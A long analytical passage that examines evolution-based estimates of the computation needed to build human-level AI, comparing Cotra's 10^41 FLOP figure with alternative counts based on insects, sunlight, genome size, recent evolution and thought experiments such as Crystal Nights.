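The lifetime estimate starts at birth, when the brain is already an unusually good learner. People can become professional players of the video games StarCraft and DOTA after a few years of training. Cotra pointed out that DeepMind's AlphaStar trained on 400,000 years of StarCraft, and OpenAI's DOTA program on 7,000 years of DOTA. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on about as much text as a person could read in 3,000 years. Human players also spent their childhoods learning about the world in general, but AlphaStar's experience amounts to thousands of childhoods. Cotra's best guess was that natural selection made animals efficient learners over hundreds of millions of generations, partly by adjusting their motivation, their attention and the way their brains grow through childhood.

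The blog essay *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* compares learning, in which experience changes the state of one brain during its life, with evolution, in which selection changes the DNA that determines how a brain starts out and how it learns. The lifetime estimate counts almost no computation for the contents of the DNA. An evolution estimate attributes nearly all the computation to them and treats childhood as a small final adjustment.

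### Worms

Cotra estimated evolution's computation by multiplying two quantities:

seconds since the first neurons × FLOP/s of all nervous systems alive at one time

Almost all animals have neurons, so nervous systems probably appeared around the time animals split from other complex life, some 600 million years ago. That is about 2 × 10^16 seconds, which Cotra rounded to 10^16.

For the second quantity, she used today's animal populations. Nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms, number between 10^20 and 10^22. The species that biologists know best, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses, and Cotra assumed that a typical nematode performs 10^4 FLOP/s, or roughly one FLOP per synapse per second. With 10^21 worms alive at once, the result is:

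10^21 worms × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^25 FLOP/s

10^25 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

Nematodes account for most of the total because they have been numerous for so long. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, nearly as much as all the nematodes, but there have been billions of people for only a tiny fraction of evolutionary time. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) puts the human population before farming at under 10 million. At Cotra's rate, those people performed less than a thousandth as much computation as the nematodes. Animals with very simple nervous systems therefore performed nearly all of the 10^41 FLOP, and most of those animals have no intelligent descendants.

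Cotra used the figure mainly as a ceiling. She was forecasting "transformative" AI, which would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, rather than human-level AI. She thought there was about a 90% chance that 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough to train it with 2020 methods, but gave 10% to the hypothesis that training would take close to evolution's total. She said she had spent less time on this hypothesis than on any of the others. She believed that researchers could improve on natural selection in fairly simple ways, but she did not lower the estimate, partly because she might have undercounted. Her sum leaves out the signalling systems that came before true neurons, for example. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, her forecast went wrong mainly because algorithms improved by about 200% a year, while she had assumed 30%. That error affects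 her dates but not her estimate of how much computation evolution used.

### Insects

Shulman and Bostrom had arrived at larger numbers eight years earlier by counting the neurons of insects. They asked how fast a computer would have to be to rerun the evolution of intelligence in a year. A program that imitates evolution creates variants of a design, scores each one and breeds from the best. The scoring rule, called the fitness function, usually takes the most computation. To score a variant for intelligence, the program would plausibly have to simulate a brain as it develops, learns and thinks, so Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons rather than animals.

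The world contains about 10^19 insects. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, there would be 10^24 insect neurons. Multiplying this by ten to cover crustaceans, birds, mammals and other animals gives 10^25. The count is deliberately high, since most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand neurons each.

The cost of simulating a neuron depends on the model:

| Model | FLOP/s per neuron |
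|---|---|
| Treats groups of neurons together | 1 to 10 |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 |
| Realistic electrical currents (the Hodgkin-Huxley model) | 1.2 million |
| Neuron divided into many compartments | About 10^9 to 10^10 |

To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, the computer must also run a billion times faster than nature. Shulman and Bostrom gave the required speed as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper figure follows from their inputs, since 10^25 neurons × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron × 10^9 is 10^44. The lower figure looks a thousand times too low, because the same calculation with 1 FLOP/s per neuron gives 10^34. A year lasts about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so running at 10^34 to 10^44 FLOP/s for a year would take a total of 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP.

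Even the lowest estimate is three times Cotra's figure, and the very simple neuron model gives 3 × 10^44 FLOP. Part of the gap comes from the insects she left out. If a typical insect has 3,000 neurons and each performs 1,000 FLOP/s, insects together perform 3 × 10^25 FLOP/s, three times as much as the worms. If every insect has a fruit fly's brain, they perform a hundred times as much as the worms. The rest of the gap comes from disagreement about how much biological detail a simulation needs, which also makes estimates for the human brain vary widely.

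### Sunlight

Both estimates depend on the number of animals alive in the distant past, which nobody has measured. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (2023), Ahuja and Schmidt tried to avoid counting animals by starting from energy. They built on a suggestion by the researcher Ege Erdil, who treated the Earth as a computer powered by the Sun. The Earth absorbs about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. By Landauer's principle, this energy limits how many bits can be erased, and therefore how many operations can be performed.

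Erdil began with the minimum cost per bit at 3 degrees above absolute zero, which allows about 10^47 erasures a year, and then made rough deductions:

- A FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures.
- Real physical systems use 10,000 to 100,000 times more energy than the theoretical minimum.
- Evolution used only a hundredth to a thousandth of the Earth's energy.
- The Earth's surface is about 100 times warmer than 3 degrees above absolute zero, which makes each erasure 100 times as expensive.

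About 10^36 FLOP a year remain, or 10^45 over a billion years.

Ahuja and Schmidt used the efficiency of a human instead of the theoretical minimum. They reasoned that a person gets more computation per joule than is obtained from the average joule of sunlight, since most sunlight never powers any information processing. They based one calculation on the energy the whole body consumes and another on the energy the brain alone consumes. Their upper bounds were about 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 FLOP respectively, just below Cotra's figure, and their best guesses were far lower, at about 2 × 10^37 and 9 × 10^37.

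The upper bounds are weaker independent support for 10^41 than they seem, because they depend heavily on assumptions about how much of the Earth's energy powered computation and how efficiently brains used it. Over a billion years, the Earth's energy budget comes to 4 × 10^33 joules. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule. Multiplying the two gives 2 × 10^47 FLOP, over three million times the larger of the two upper bounds. Getting 6 × 10^40 instead requires assuming that only about three ten-millionths of the energy powered computation, or that brains are much less efficient than Carlsmith's central figure implies. A fraction that small may well be right, because plants capture little of the sunlight and nervous systems use little of what plants capture, but estimating it is about as hard as estimating the number of worms. Ahuja and Schmidt posted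 *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor* as an unpolished draft, and it's best read as showing that a total well below 10^41 is possible.

### The rest of the world

All the animal counts cover only the computation needed to simulate nervous systems. Sempere (2022) objected in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* that neurons respond to stimuli, so rerunning evolution would also require simulating an environment to supply them. Similarly, a program that learns Go has to keep track of the board as well as run its own network. Sempere did not dispute the neuron count and accepted that a literal rerun of evolution would probably produce something as intelligent as humans, but argued that Cotra's figure omits some of the computation this would take.

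The size of the correction depends on how detailed the world must be. Sempere gave as reference points the game Minecraft, which needs a computer with about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, and a supercomputer with 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s that Britain had bought just to simulate the atmosphere. Running Minecraft for all of Cotra's 10^16 seconds would add 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and running the supercomputer for that long would add 6 × 10^32, both less than a hundred-millionth of 10^41.

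But a single Minecraft world is small for 10^21 worms. If the environment instead received as much computation as the neurons, 10^25 FLOP/s, Cotra's total would only double. The Earth's surface covers about 5 × 10^14 square metres, so each 10-metre by 10-metre square would get 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, enough to run four copies of Minecraft. That seems generous for large animals, but dividing the 10^25 FLOP/s among the worms gives each only 10^4 FLOP/s. If every worm needed surroundings as elaborate as a Minecraft world, simulating the environment would take 5 × 10^48 FLOP, about 50 million times as much as simulating the neurons.

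Shulman and Bostrom had already considered this difficulty and thought it manageable. AI programs often learn in abstract settings, such as symbolic mathematics or simple games, that take little computation to run. A well-chosen test might also measure an animal's competence in far fewer operations than its brain would perform in a lifetime. They thought the best environment for evolving intelligence was unlikely to be the one most like nature, since natural selection also favors fast instincts and sharp eyesight. A designer could instead build an environment that favors abstract reasoning.

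Simulating a simpler, designed world is a good option for someone who wants to evolve intelligence with less computation, but it is less useful for setting an upper bound on the computation needed. The evolution estimate is appealing as an upper bound because evolution on Earth is known to have worked once, whereas an estimate for a designed world depends on a guess about which features of the Earth mattered. Ahuja and Schmidt originally planned to calculate the computation needed for the least detailed world that would do. They gave up after about 15 hours, partly because they could not say which organisms were irrelevant to human evolution, or how small a planet could be before it had too few habitats.

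*Examining Evolution* takes Sempere's line of thought much further. If selection acts on DNA, neurons have no special status, because hearts, guts and the weather also affect survival. The essay therefore counts atoms. It assumes 10^28 atoms per person, 10^10 people, a further factor of 10^6 for other life and the environment, and one calculation per atom per second for 10^16 seconds. It gives the product as 10^70, but the factors multiply to 10^60, as Ahuja and Schmidt noticed. One calculation per second is also far too few to simulate an atom, so such a simulation would need even more computation.

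The argument about neurons is right about how selection works, but it doesn't show that a simulation has to include every atom. An engineer who simulates a bridge does not track the atoms in the river. The quantity that matters for AI is how much a person would have to compute to get a result similar to evolution's, not how much computation evolution physically did. Ahuja and Schmidt remark that critics of Cotra's figure rarely say which of the two they mean. The amount a person would have to compute could be above 10^41 FLOP if intelligence needs rich surroundings to evolve, but we can learn little about it from the 10^60 figure. Sempere recommended changing forecasts by only 0.1% to 10%, depending on how heavily a person had relied on the evolution estimate.

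### Counting only the recent past

One way to exclude the many worms that may be irrelevant is to count only the part of evolution that produced human abilities. A later simplification of Cotra's forecast gives ranges for three such counts. The table multiplies the number of lives in each by 10^24 FLOP, the estimate for one lifetime.

| Period | Generations | Individuals alive at once | Lives | FLOP at 10^24 per life | Published range |
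|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent human history | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10^7 | 10^31 | 10^31 to 10^35 |
| All of human evolution | 100,000 | 1 million | 10^11 | 10^35 | 10^35 to 10^39 |
| Mammals | 1 million | 1 billion | 10^15 | 10^39 | 10^39 to 10^43 |

The middle of each published range is supposed to represent developers who are as efficient as evolution, with room for error in both directions. But each range starts at the simple product and extends upward, so all three look about a hundred times too high.

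The mammal row has a bigger problem. Its range reaches 10^43 FLOP, a hundred times Cotra's total for every animal that ever lived, because it charges each mammal for a human brain and a human upbringing. Most mammals have been far smaller than people. Cotra put a mouse's brain at about 10^12 FLOP/s, so a mouse that lives for a year performs about 3 × 10^19 FLOP. A million generations is also too few, since at one generation a year it covers only a million years. With 100 million generations of a billion mice each, the total is:

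10^8 × 10^9 × 3 × 10^19 = 3 × 10^36 FLOP

Mammals therefore probably account for a small part of Cotra's 10^41, perhaps less than a ten-thousandth.

A count that covers a short stretch of evolution is useful only if developers already have the equivalent of its starting point. The first row covers the evolution of people from slightly earlier people, who already had large brains and probably language. Using 10^31 FLOP as the estimate of evolution's contribution therefore assumes that developers can get a brain of that kind without any further computation. The mammal count assumes less, but it still starts from an animal with a working visual system and a brain that learns from experience. Counting generations cannot show whether developers already have the equivalent of either starting point, because that depends on the state of AI.

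Cotra reached another intermediate figure by considering what evolution handed down instead of how many animals it used. A human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, and that is all selection had to get right, since each brain then grows from it. She imagined developers searching for a program with about as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes, 7.5 × 10^8. They would need very roughly one trial for each number. Each trial would last about five years of the system's experience, because it can take years to find out which of two animals learns better. On a machine that runs at 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times her central figure for the brain, this comes to:

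7.5 × 10^8 trials × 1.6 × 10^8 seconds × 10^16 FLOP/s ≈ 10^33 FLOP

Her full calculation, which allowed for uncertainty in each of these inputs, had a median of 3 × 10^33. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact, because they would probably have to understand how genes specify a brain or invent an equally efficient scheme. She also calculated that a mouse-sized version of such a system, able to pick up a new video game in about an hour, would have cost only about $2 million to train. Nobody had built one by 2020, despite various attempts, and she took that as evidence against the idea.

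### Ten to a hundred lifetimes

The claim that brain-based estimates are too low charges only a factor of ten to a hundred for evolution. To compare that with the totals above, it helps to measure them in human lifetimes of 10^24 FLOP. Cotra's figure converts as follows:

10^41 FLOP ÷ 10^24 FLOP = 10^17 lifetimes

If developers can produce whatever a newborn brain has that makes a human upbringing sufficient, using the computation of only 10 to 100 of those lifetimes, they will need 10^15 to 10^16 times less computation than evolution used. The table gives the reduction that each of the other totals would require.

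| What the estimate counts | Total FLOP | Lifetimes | Discount needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent human history | 10^31 | 10^7 | 10^5 to 10^6 |
| Search for a program the size of a genome | 3 × 10^33 | 3 × 10^9 | 3 × 10^7 to 3 × 10^8 |
| Sunlight, at the brain's efficiency (best guess) | 9 × 10^37 | 9 × 10^13 | About 10^12 to 10^13 |
| All nervous systems, mostly worms | 10^41 | 10^17 | 10^15 to 10^16 |
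| All nervous systems, mostly insects (very simple neuron model) | 3 × 10^44 | 3 × 10^20 | 3 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^19 |
| Every atom | 10^60 | 10^36 | 10^34 to 10^35 |

The result changes slightly if the factor for evolution is applied to a total that already includes ten times the lifetime estimate for experiments. Developers then need roughly 100 to 1,000 lifetimes of computation, and the reduction from Cotra's figure shrinks to a factor of between 10^14 and 10^15.

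The claim assumes that engineers can recover the useful part of what evolution found with about a quadrillion to ten quadrillion times less computation than evolution used. By Cotra's count, the world's nematodes perform 10 to 100 human lifetimes of computation in one to ten seconds. Her own evolution hypothesis allowed a much smaller reduction. According to *Examining Evolution*, better algorithms in her model could lower the computation required to 0.001% of its 2020 level at the lowest, a reduction by a factor of 10^5. However, she had defined the hypothesis as the case in which human ingenuity saves little computation, and she thought routes that need less were more likely.

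A discount of 10^15 could be right, since evolution was not directed at intelligence and did not limit the computation done by simple animals such as worms. But the evolution estimates give no reason to choose this discount over a much smaller or larger one. Shulman and Bostrom expected engineers to avoid many of evolution's inefficiencies, but they could find no basis for even a rough figure and wrote that the savings "could be 5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". Cutting Cotra's total by 5 orders of magnitude would still leave a trillion lifetimes of human brain computation, while cutting it by 25 would leave 10^16 FLOP, which one human brain performs in about ten seconds.

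## Whether AI developers must repeat evolution's work

How much of evolution's computation developers can skip depends on what a newborn brain has that a new computer program lacks. The premise is that developers must find an equivalent of that inborn starting point, and that finding it multiplies the total computation by ten to a hundred.

AI developers could search for a design that learns as well as a newborn, then train it for about one lifetime. Or they could settle for a worse learner and train it for longer, on more data. The search only has to be done once, since later systems can reuse the design, while a worse learner increases the computing power needed for every training run. If the search consists of experiments, an estimate could count it twice, because the tenfold factor for prototyping already covers what AI companies spend on looking for better methods.

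In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) made a strong case that the starting point matters. He argued that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than clever learning algorithms, and that animals learn quickly because they are born with highly structured connections in their brains. A spider can build a web soon after birth, and a monkey already fears snakes. If human intelligence works the same way, a developer who copied only the brain's learning rule would need far more than one childhood's worth of training. But building webs and fearing snakes are very different from intellectual work, and human babies can do very little. Developers only need to replace the inborn features that help a person become, say, a competent engineer.

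### The size of the genome

The small size of the human genome is one reason to think evolution's contribution is small. The genome's 3 billion or so chemical letters take up about 750 megabytes, and much of that probably does nothing important. Only about 8% shows signs that selection has preserved it across mammals, which leaves some 60 megabytes to specify the entire body, not just the brain. A much looser test, which counts any DNA with biochemical activity, gives about 80%, or 600 megabytes.

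Neither figure is large enough for a list of the brain's connections. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) estimate that recording the wiring of the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, would take at least 10^15 bits, and that this is 100,000 to a million times what the genome can hold. The genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain, such as which types of cell connect to which, and experience must supply most of the detail.

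But a short description can take a huge number of guesses to find. A password of 100 random bits fits in 13 bytes, yet someone who can only test complete guesses will need about 6 × 10^29 of them on average. If they can test each bit separately, 100 tests are enough. The number of tests a search needs therefore depends on the feedback as well as on the length of the answer. Evolution does get feedback on partial improvements, since an animal with a slightly better brain may leave slightly more descendants, but each test takes an animal's lifetime.

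Shuvaev and colleagues used a network with about 600,000 connection strengths to recognise handwritten digits, and a much smaller network, with about 2,000 adjustable numbers, as its "genome". The small network takes labels for any two neurons in the large one and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The best-performing genome produced a network that recognised 94% of digits before any training of its own, compared with 10% for random connections and about 98% after full training. A genome a third of that size produced a network that recognised 79%.

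To find those 2,000 numbers, the researchers trained the large network for a few steps, fitted the small network to the result, used the small network to rebuild the large one, and repeated the cycle. Finding the short description therefore took many rounds of training the large network. The digit genome was also rather narrow, as it did not help the network learn to recognise clothing and even slowed it slightly at first. The researchers did see useful transfer on harder problems.

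The size of the genome is therefore a poor guide to how much computation it would take to find an equivalent, but it does limit how much developers have to find. Whatever makes a newborn a good learner takes up at most a few hundred megabytes, and quite possibly less than 60, which is within the size range of software that people write.

### The genome as program code

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Byrnes compared the genome to the code that programmers write to train and run a game-playing program. In this comparison, evolution corresponds to the programmers, learning within a lifetime to the training, and an adult's way of thinking to the trained program. If he is right, people will work out a good learning algorithm largely by thinking and testing, and they will need computing power only for the machine's equivalent of growing up. The factor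 for evolution would then be close to one.

He argued that people, rather than an automated search, would probably do this work. Automated search is good at producing programs that need little computing power to run and are too complicated to write by hand. An image recogniser fits both conditions, because a computer can run it thousands of times a second and nobody can write down everything that makes a truck look like a truck. Running a learning algorithm, by contrast, can occupy a large cluster for weeks, and the algorithm is simple enough for people to write because it rests on a few general principles, such as that things seen before are likely to turn up again. People invented all the well-known learning algorithms. Even for AlphaStar, whose learning method had many interlocking parts, automated tuning chose at most some numerical settings.

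The case against repeating evolution's search is stronger because each trial would be slow. To find out whether a candidate brain learns well, a developer has to let it grow up. Byrnes guessed that early versions would take at least weeks or months per trial, and perhaps over a year. At that speed, an automated search might gain a few dozen bits of information during a project, while 60 megabytes is about 500 million bits. Rather than wait for such a search to design a brain from scratch, developers would look at each result, form a theory about what went wrong and run smaller tests.

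None of this proves that people can design the algorithm. Byrnes acknowledged that a critic could accept his argument about automated search and still think humans are not clever enough to design the algorithm by hand. He is optimistic because of the cortex, which he describes in *Foom & Doom 1* as roughly 100 million copies of one repeating unit, suggesting a fairly simple algorithm. He also says that after decades of research nobody knows how the cortex works, and that dozens of theories about its layers contradict one another. One would expect this if the algorithm were simple but hard to guess, but also if the useful part of the genome were megabytes of special cases, as Zador's view suggests, and developers had to find a substitute for each of them.

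Language models are a partial exception to Byrnes's claim that people invent learning algorithms. He noted that GPT-3 can in a sense learn from the text it is given, because its earlier layers pick up information that its later layers use. This ability emerged when its programmers trained a large network to predict text, without their having written it. Byrnes doubted that human-level AI could rely on this kind of learning, partly because the model could only use a limited amount of text at once. Still, an automated process found a useful learning method in a single training run, without training and discarding thousands of complete minds. If more of the brain's abilities can emerge in this way, developers may get much of what they need without running anything like evolution.

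### Blind search and engineering

Evolution was a poor way to search for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom listed several inefficiencies, all of which an engineer could avoid fairly easily. Much of natural selection favored traits other than intelligence, as in the endless contest between immune systems and parasites. Mutations that had always been lethal kept occurring, and evolution could not make use of the fact that similar mutations have similar effects. A cleverer animal might also leave fewer descendants, since a large brain uses energy and takes time to mature, and in a dangerous place the animal may die before it benefits from what it has learned.

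Engineers can also use gradients, which show how a small change in each of a network's adjustable numbers would affect its error. Testing a random mutation shows only whether that mutation helped. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, calculates the gradients by working backwards through the network, which takes about twice as much computation as running it forwards. In a network with a billion adjustable numbers, getting the same information by changing one number at a time would take a billion runs, so backpropagation reduces the computation by a factor of several hundred million.

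Most of those eight or nine orders of magnitude should not be subtracted from the evolution estimate, because backpropagation corresponds to the learning a brain does during its lifetime, and brains don't learn by random mutation either. To replace evolution with gradients, developers would have to calculate how a change in the initial design affects the adult's abilities after years of learning. Researchers can do this for short periods of learning, but for a whole childhood the calculation would be extremely long and probably unstable.

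Developers can also copy features of the brain, whereas evolution had no existing brain to copy. The designers of early image-recognition networks, for example, borrowed from the visual cortex the idea of neurons that each respond to a small patch of the image. Developers don't have to search for the features they copy. They also do some of the searching through their own reasoning, which doesn't add to the computing power needed as long as humans do it.

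In the discussion under Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), the AI theorist Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that brain-based estimates work as upper limits only if evolution could not discover kinds of algorithm that people would miss. Evolution worked without foresight for 600 million years and might well have found something that nobody would think to try. Nobody can rule this out in advance, but engineers are less likely to miss such an algorithm if they can examine a working brain.

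### A larger primate brain

The last stretch of human evolution looks short. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about 6 million years ago, roughly 1% of the time since nervous systems appeared. The two genomes differ in between 1% and 2% of their letters, so if 60 megabytes of the human genome matter, only about one megabyte of that is new. The human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but it has the same main parts and about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. Perhaps evolution mostly enlarged an existing design. *Foom & Doom 1* adds that humans went on to use this slightly altered brain to invent farming, computers and rockets, though selection had not prepared it for any of them.

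If so, the step from ape to human should take little computation to copy, since making a network larger is the first thing AI developers try. Evolution used a great deal of computation on the step because it tested each change on whole populations over thousands of generations. An engineer who suspects that size matters can test the idea with a few training runs.

However, this argument covers only the last step, scaling up a primate brain into a human one. The primate brain itself took more than 500 million years to evolve, and developers who lack an equivalent still have to find one. It is hard to judge whether current networks are an equivalent, because they can write, which apes cannot, but until recently they were much worse than most mammals at moving around a cluttered room.

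Other animals give some reason to think the earlier steps were not especially hard either. Shulman and Bostrom note that the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools too, and one captive crow bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Fairly clever animals apparently evolved several times by separate routes. But their ways of thinking may not scale up to human ability, just as a chess program's methods do not.

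### What human text passes on

A language model starts with random connections, but it is then trained on an enormous amount of writing by people who had evolved brains and long educations. It does not have to rediscover arithmetic or work out from scratch that people resent being cheated. Early humans had no such help, and Byrnes suggests that this slowed them down, because there was little point in sharing ideas when nobody was listening, and vice versa.

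However, the lifetime estimate already accounts for much of this inheritance. Children also learn from parents, schools and books, and the estimate of 10^24 FLOP is for a child who grows up with all of them. Human text reduces the factor for evolution only if it also supplies things that children are born with.

Training text probably supplies some of what evolution gave the human brain. People write about what they notice and care about, so a model that learns to predict their writing picks up a sense of which details matter in a scene or a conversation. A baby gets part of that sense from its genes. But text does not record how the writer's brain learned. Similarly, a program can learn from a library of chess games which moves strong players make, but not how a beginner's brain changes over a hundred games. So a model can gain a great deal of knowledge from text and still learn slowly.

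### A child's words and a model's tokens

The amount of text that language models need suggests that they learn slowly. Children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, or less than 100 million by the age of 13. Qwen3, a family of language models that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025, trained on about 36 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A hundred million words is about 130 million tokens, so Qwen3 trained on almost 300,000 times as much language as a child hears by that age.

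Someone could take this ratio as a measure of evolution's contribution, but it compares data, and the premise is about computation. The largest Qwen3 model uses 22 billion of its adjustable numbers for each token. Training takes about six FLOP per number per token:

6 × (2.2 × 10^10) × (3.6 × 10^13) ≈ 5 × 10^24 FLOP

Thirteen years at 10^15 FLOP/s is about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. The model therefore used about twelve times as much computation as the child, not 300,000 times as much. It read far more words than the child but used far less computation on each one. Developers choose this balance because text has been plentiful and computation expensive.

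The BabyLM challenge is a contest to train language models on at most 100 million words, no more than a child hears. In its first round, in 2023, the best entries scored higher on the organisers' language tests than some models trained on trillions of words, although the entries went over their text many times. The tests mainly covered grammar and basic understanding, so the result does not show that 100 million words would be enough for a model to do a lawyer's job.

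The comparison also leaves out how much more Qwen3 learns and how much the child learns from besides words. Qwen3 covers 119 languages and dialects, along with programming and a good deal of science, and no child learns a hundredth of that. The child has a body, can ask questions and sees the world. If each of the million fibres from one eye sends ten signals a second, as Moravec assumed, that eye sends nearly 3 × 10^15 signals in 13 years of waking life, about 75 times the number of tokens that Qwen3 was trained on. Sight cannot be the main reason children need fewer words, though, since blind children learn to speak well.

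Some of the gap is surely due to the brain's better starting point or learning rule. Cotra set her forecast well above the lifetime estimate partly because of how much data models need. Byrnes answered in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021) that the gap is a property of today's neural networks, and that an algorithm similar to the brain's would presumably learn from a similar amount of data. He is right, but until someone finds such an algorithm, developers have to train models that learn less efficiently, and train them for longer.

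### Luck that observers cannot see

All these arguments treat evolution on Earth as a fair sample of how hard intelligence is to find. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that it may not be. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000, any intelligent beings who exist will find that evolution produced them. We therefore cannot tell from our own existence alone which is the case.

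The evolution estimate may be too low to serve as an upper limit. If only one planet in a million would have got as far as Earth did, a developer who reran evolution would need about a million attempts on average, which would raise Cotra's estimate from 10^41 FLOP to 10^47.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main approaches with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, ten people wake up in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, a thousand people wake up in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You learn that your room is one of the first ten. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were chosen at random from the people who exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% are after tails, so your room number makes heads a hundred times as likely as tails. The self-indication assumption adds that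 your existence is evidence that there are many people. That favours tails by a hundred to one, which cancels the first effect and leaves the odds even.

The self-indication assumption nearly eliminates the problem of luck. Worlds where intelligence evolves easily contain far more people like us, so we are almost certainly in one of them. Few people will find this satisfying, because the conclusion would hold despite nearly any amount of biological evidence against it. The same reasoning also makes it certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, for anyone who initially gave that idea a nonzero probability.

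Under the self-sampling assumption, the evidence has to come from details that luck would not explain. The octopus and the crow are useful here, because neither had to become clever for humans to exist. Timing is useful too. Suppose that intelligence required several "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all of them happen in time, the steps tend to be spread evenly over the available period. If a planet is habitable for T billion years and there are n hard steps, the chance that the last one is complete by time t is

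(t / T)^n

The Earth may be habitable for 5.5 billion years in total, with about 1.1 billion left. If evolution had to complete seven hard steps to produce us, the chance of finishing as early as it did is (4.4 / 5.5)^7, or 21%. With 20 steps the chance falls to about 1%, and with hundreds it is negligible. So evolution could have depended on luck for a few hard steps, but not for hundreds of them.

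Luck is also unlikely to have helped much since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. If there were seven hard steps and the last has only just happened, the other six fall at random over 4.4 billion years, and the chance that any of them falls in the last 6 million is under 1%. This supports the view that the step from ape to human was small, though it still allows for one lucky change. The argument is less reassuring about nervous systems. Shulman and Bostrom treat these as having evolved only once in the line that led to humans, octopuses and crows, so if neurons do something subtle that took extraordinary luck to evolve, all three inherited it.

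The selection effect matters much less for developers who do not plan to rerun evolution. They can study the brain that already exists, however unlikely it was to evolve.

### Rerunning evolution with shortcuts

A thought experiment gives an idea of what a serious attempt to rerun evolution would need. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021; an OOM is an order of magnitude), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagined that computers had suddenly become a trillion times faster in 2016, and asked what people could have built by the end of 2020. A project that would have used 10^23 FLOP in reality could use 10^35 in this scenario.

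One of his five answers, "Crystal Nights", takes its name from a short story. Developers build a virtual world the size of a planet, fill it with simple creatures and let them evolve, for a billion simulated years if necessary. By Cotra's estimate this takes 10^41 FLOP, a million times more than they have, so Kokotajlo suggested ways to save:

- Start with large-brained land animals instead of worms, which he thought might save a factor of ten to a hundred or more.
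- Make large brains cheap to grow and feed, and let parents pass on parts of their trained brains.
- Stop wasteful contests, such as the one for bigger antlers, and intervene when a species gets stuck.
- Reward intelligence directly, for example with monoliths that hand out food to creatures that solve puzzles.

Kokotajlo compared the last of these to dog breeding, which changes animals much faster than natural selection does. He gave a number only for the first shortcut. If that shortcut saves a factor of a hundred, the others must together save another factor of ten thousand. That seems possible, but Kokotajlo, who described himself as a philosopher and not an evolutionary biologist, did not try to show it.

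A mouse's brain performs about 3 × 10^19 FLOP in a year, so the budget of 10^35 FLOP would be enough to simulate the brains of a billion mice for about 3 million years, or those of 10^11 people from birth to adulthood, for instance a million people in each of 100,000 generations. Breeding for intelligence on that scale might well work. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that at least one of his projects would produce transformative AI, but most of them relied on other methods, such as a much larger language model, so his estimate is only weak evidence about Crystal Nights in particular.

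Even with all the shortcuts, rerunning evolution would take 10^35 FLOP, which is 100 billion lifetimes of computation, while the claim under examination allows ten to a hundred. The developers of Crystal Nights would have to find a further saving of 10^9 to 10^10 after making evolution a million times more efficient. Cleverer breeding is unlikely to achieve this, because a hundred lifetimes is only enough to raise a hundred candidates. A factor of a hundred therefore makes sense only if developers do something other than rerun evolution.

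### How large the factor could be

A factor near one is plausible if people design a good learning algorithm, as Byrnes expects, or if ordinary training produces one as a by-product. The small genome and the short evolutionary distance from apes to humans support this but don't establish it. Developers would still need to run many experiments, but the tenfold factor for prototyping already accounts for those.

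An automated search that judges each candidate design by letting it develop to maturity would need far more computing power than brain-based estimates suggest. Cotra estimated that searching this way for a program the size of a genome would take about 3 × 10^33 FLOP, or 3 billion lifetimes of human brain computation, and the approach in "Crystal Nights" would take more. The requirement could be higher still if evolution was lucky in ways we can't observe. These figures are a good reason to expect that nobody will build human-level AI this way, but they are a poor guide to how much computing power other methods will need.

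A factor of ten to a hundred is plausible if developers never find an equivalent of the newborn brain and make up for it with longer training. Qwen3 used about twelve times as much computation as a human brain does during childhood, so developers are willing to use this much, but it was not a human-level system, and its training doesn't show how much more such a system would need. If the factor represents longer training, it applies to the final training run and can be multiplied by another ten to account for experiments. If it represents the search for a better design, multiplying by both counts much of the same work twice.

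## Whether machines need more operations than brains for the same work

Experimenting and replacing evolution's search both add to the computing power needed to find a system. A finished system might also perform more operations than a brain does for the same job, just as one program can take far more steps than another to sort the same list. If mature AI systems do this, 10^15 FLOP/s is too low even for running a mind, and so is every total based on it. A first version's inefficiency is a separate matter, since engineers can remove much of it within a few years.

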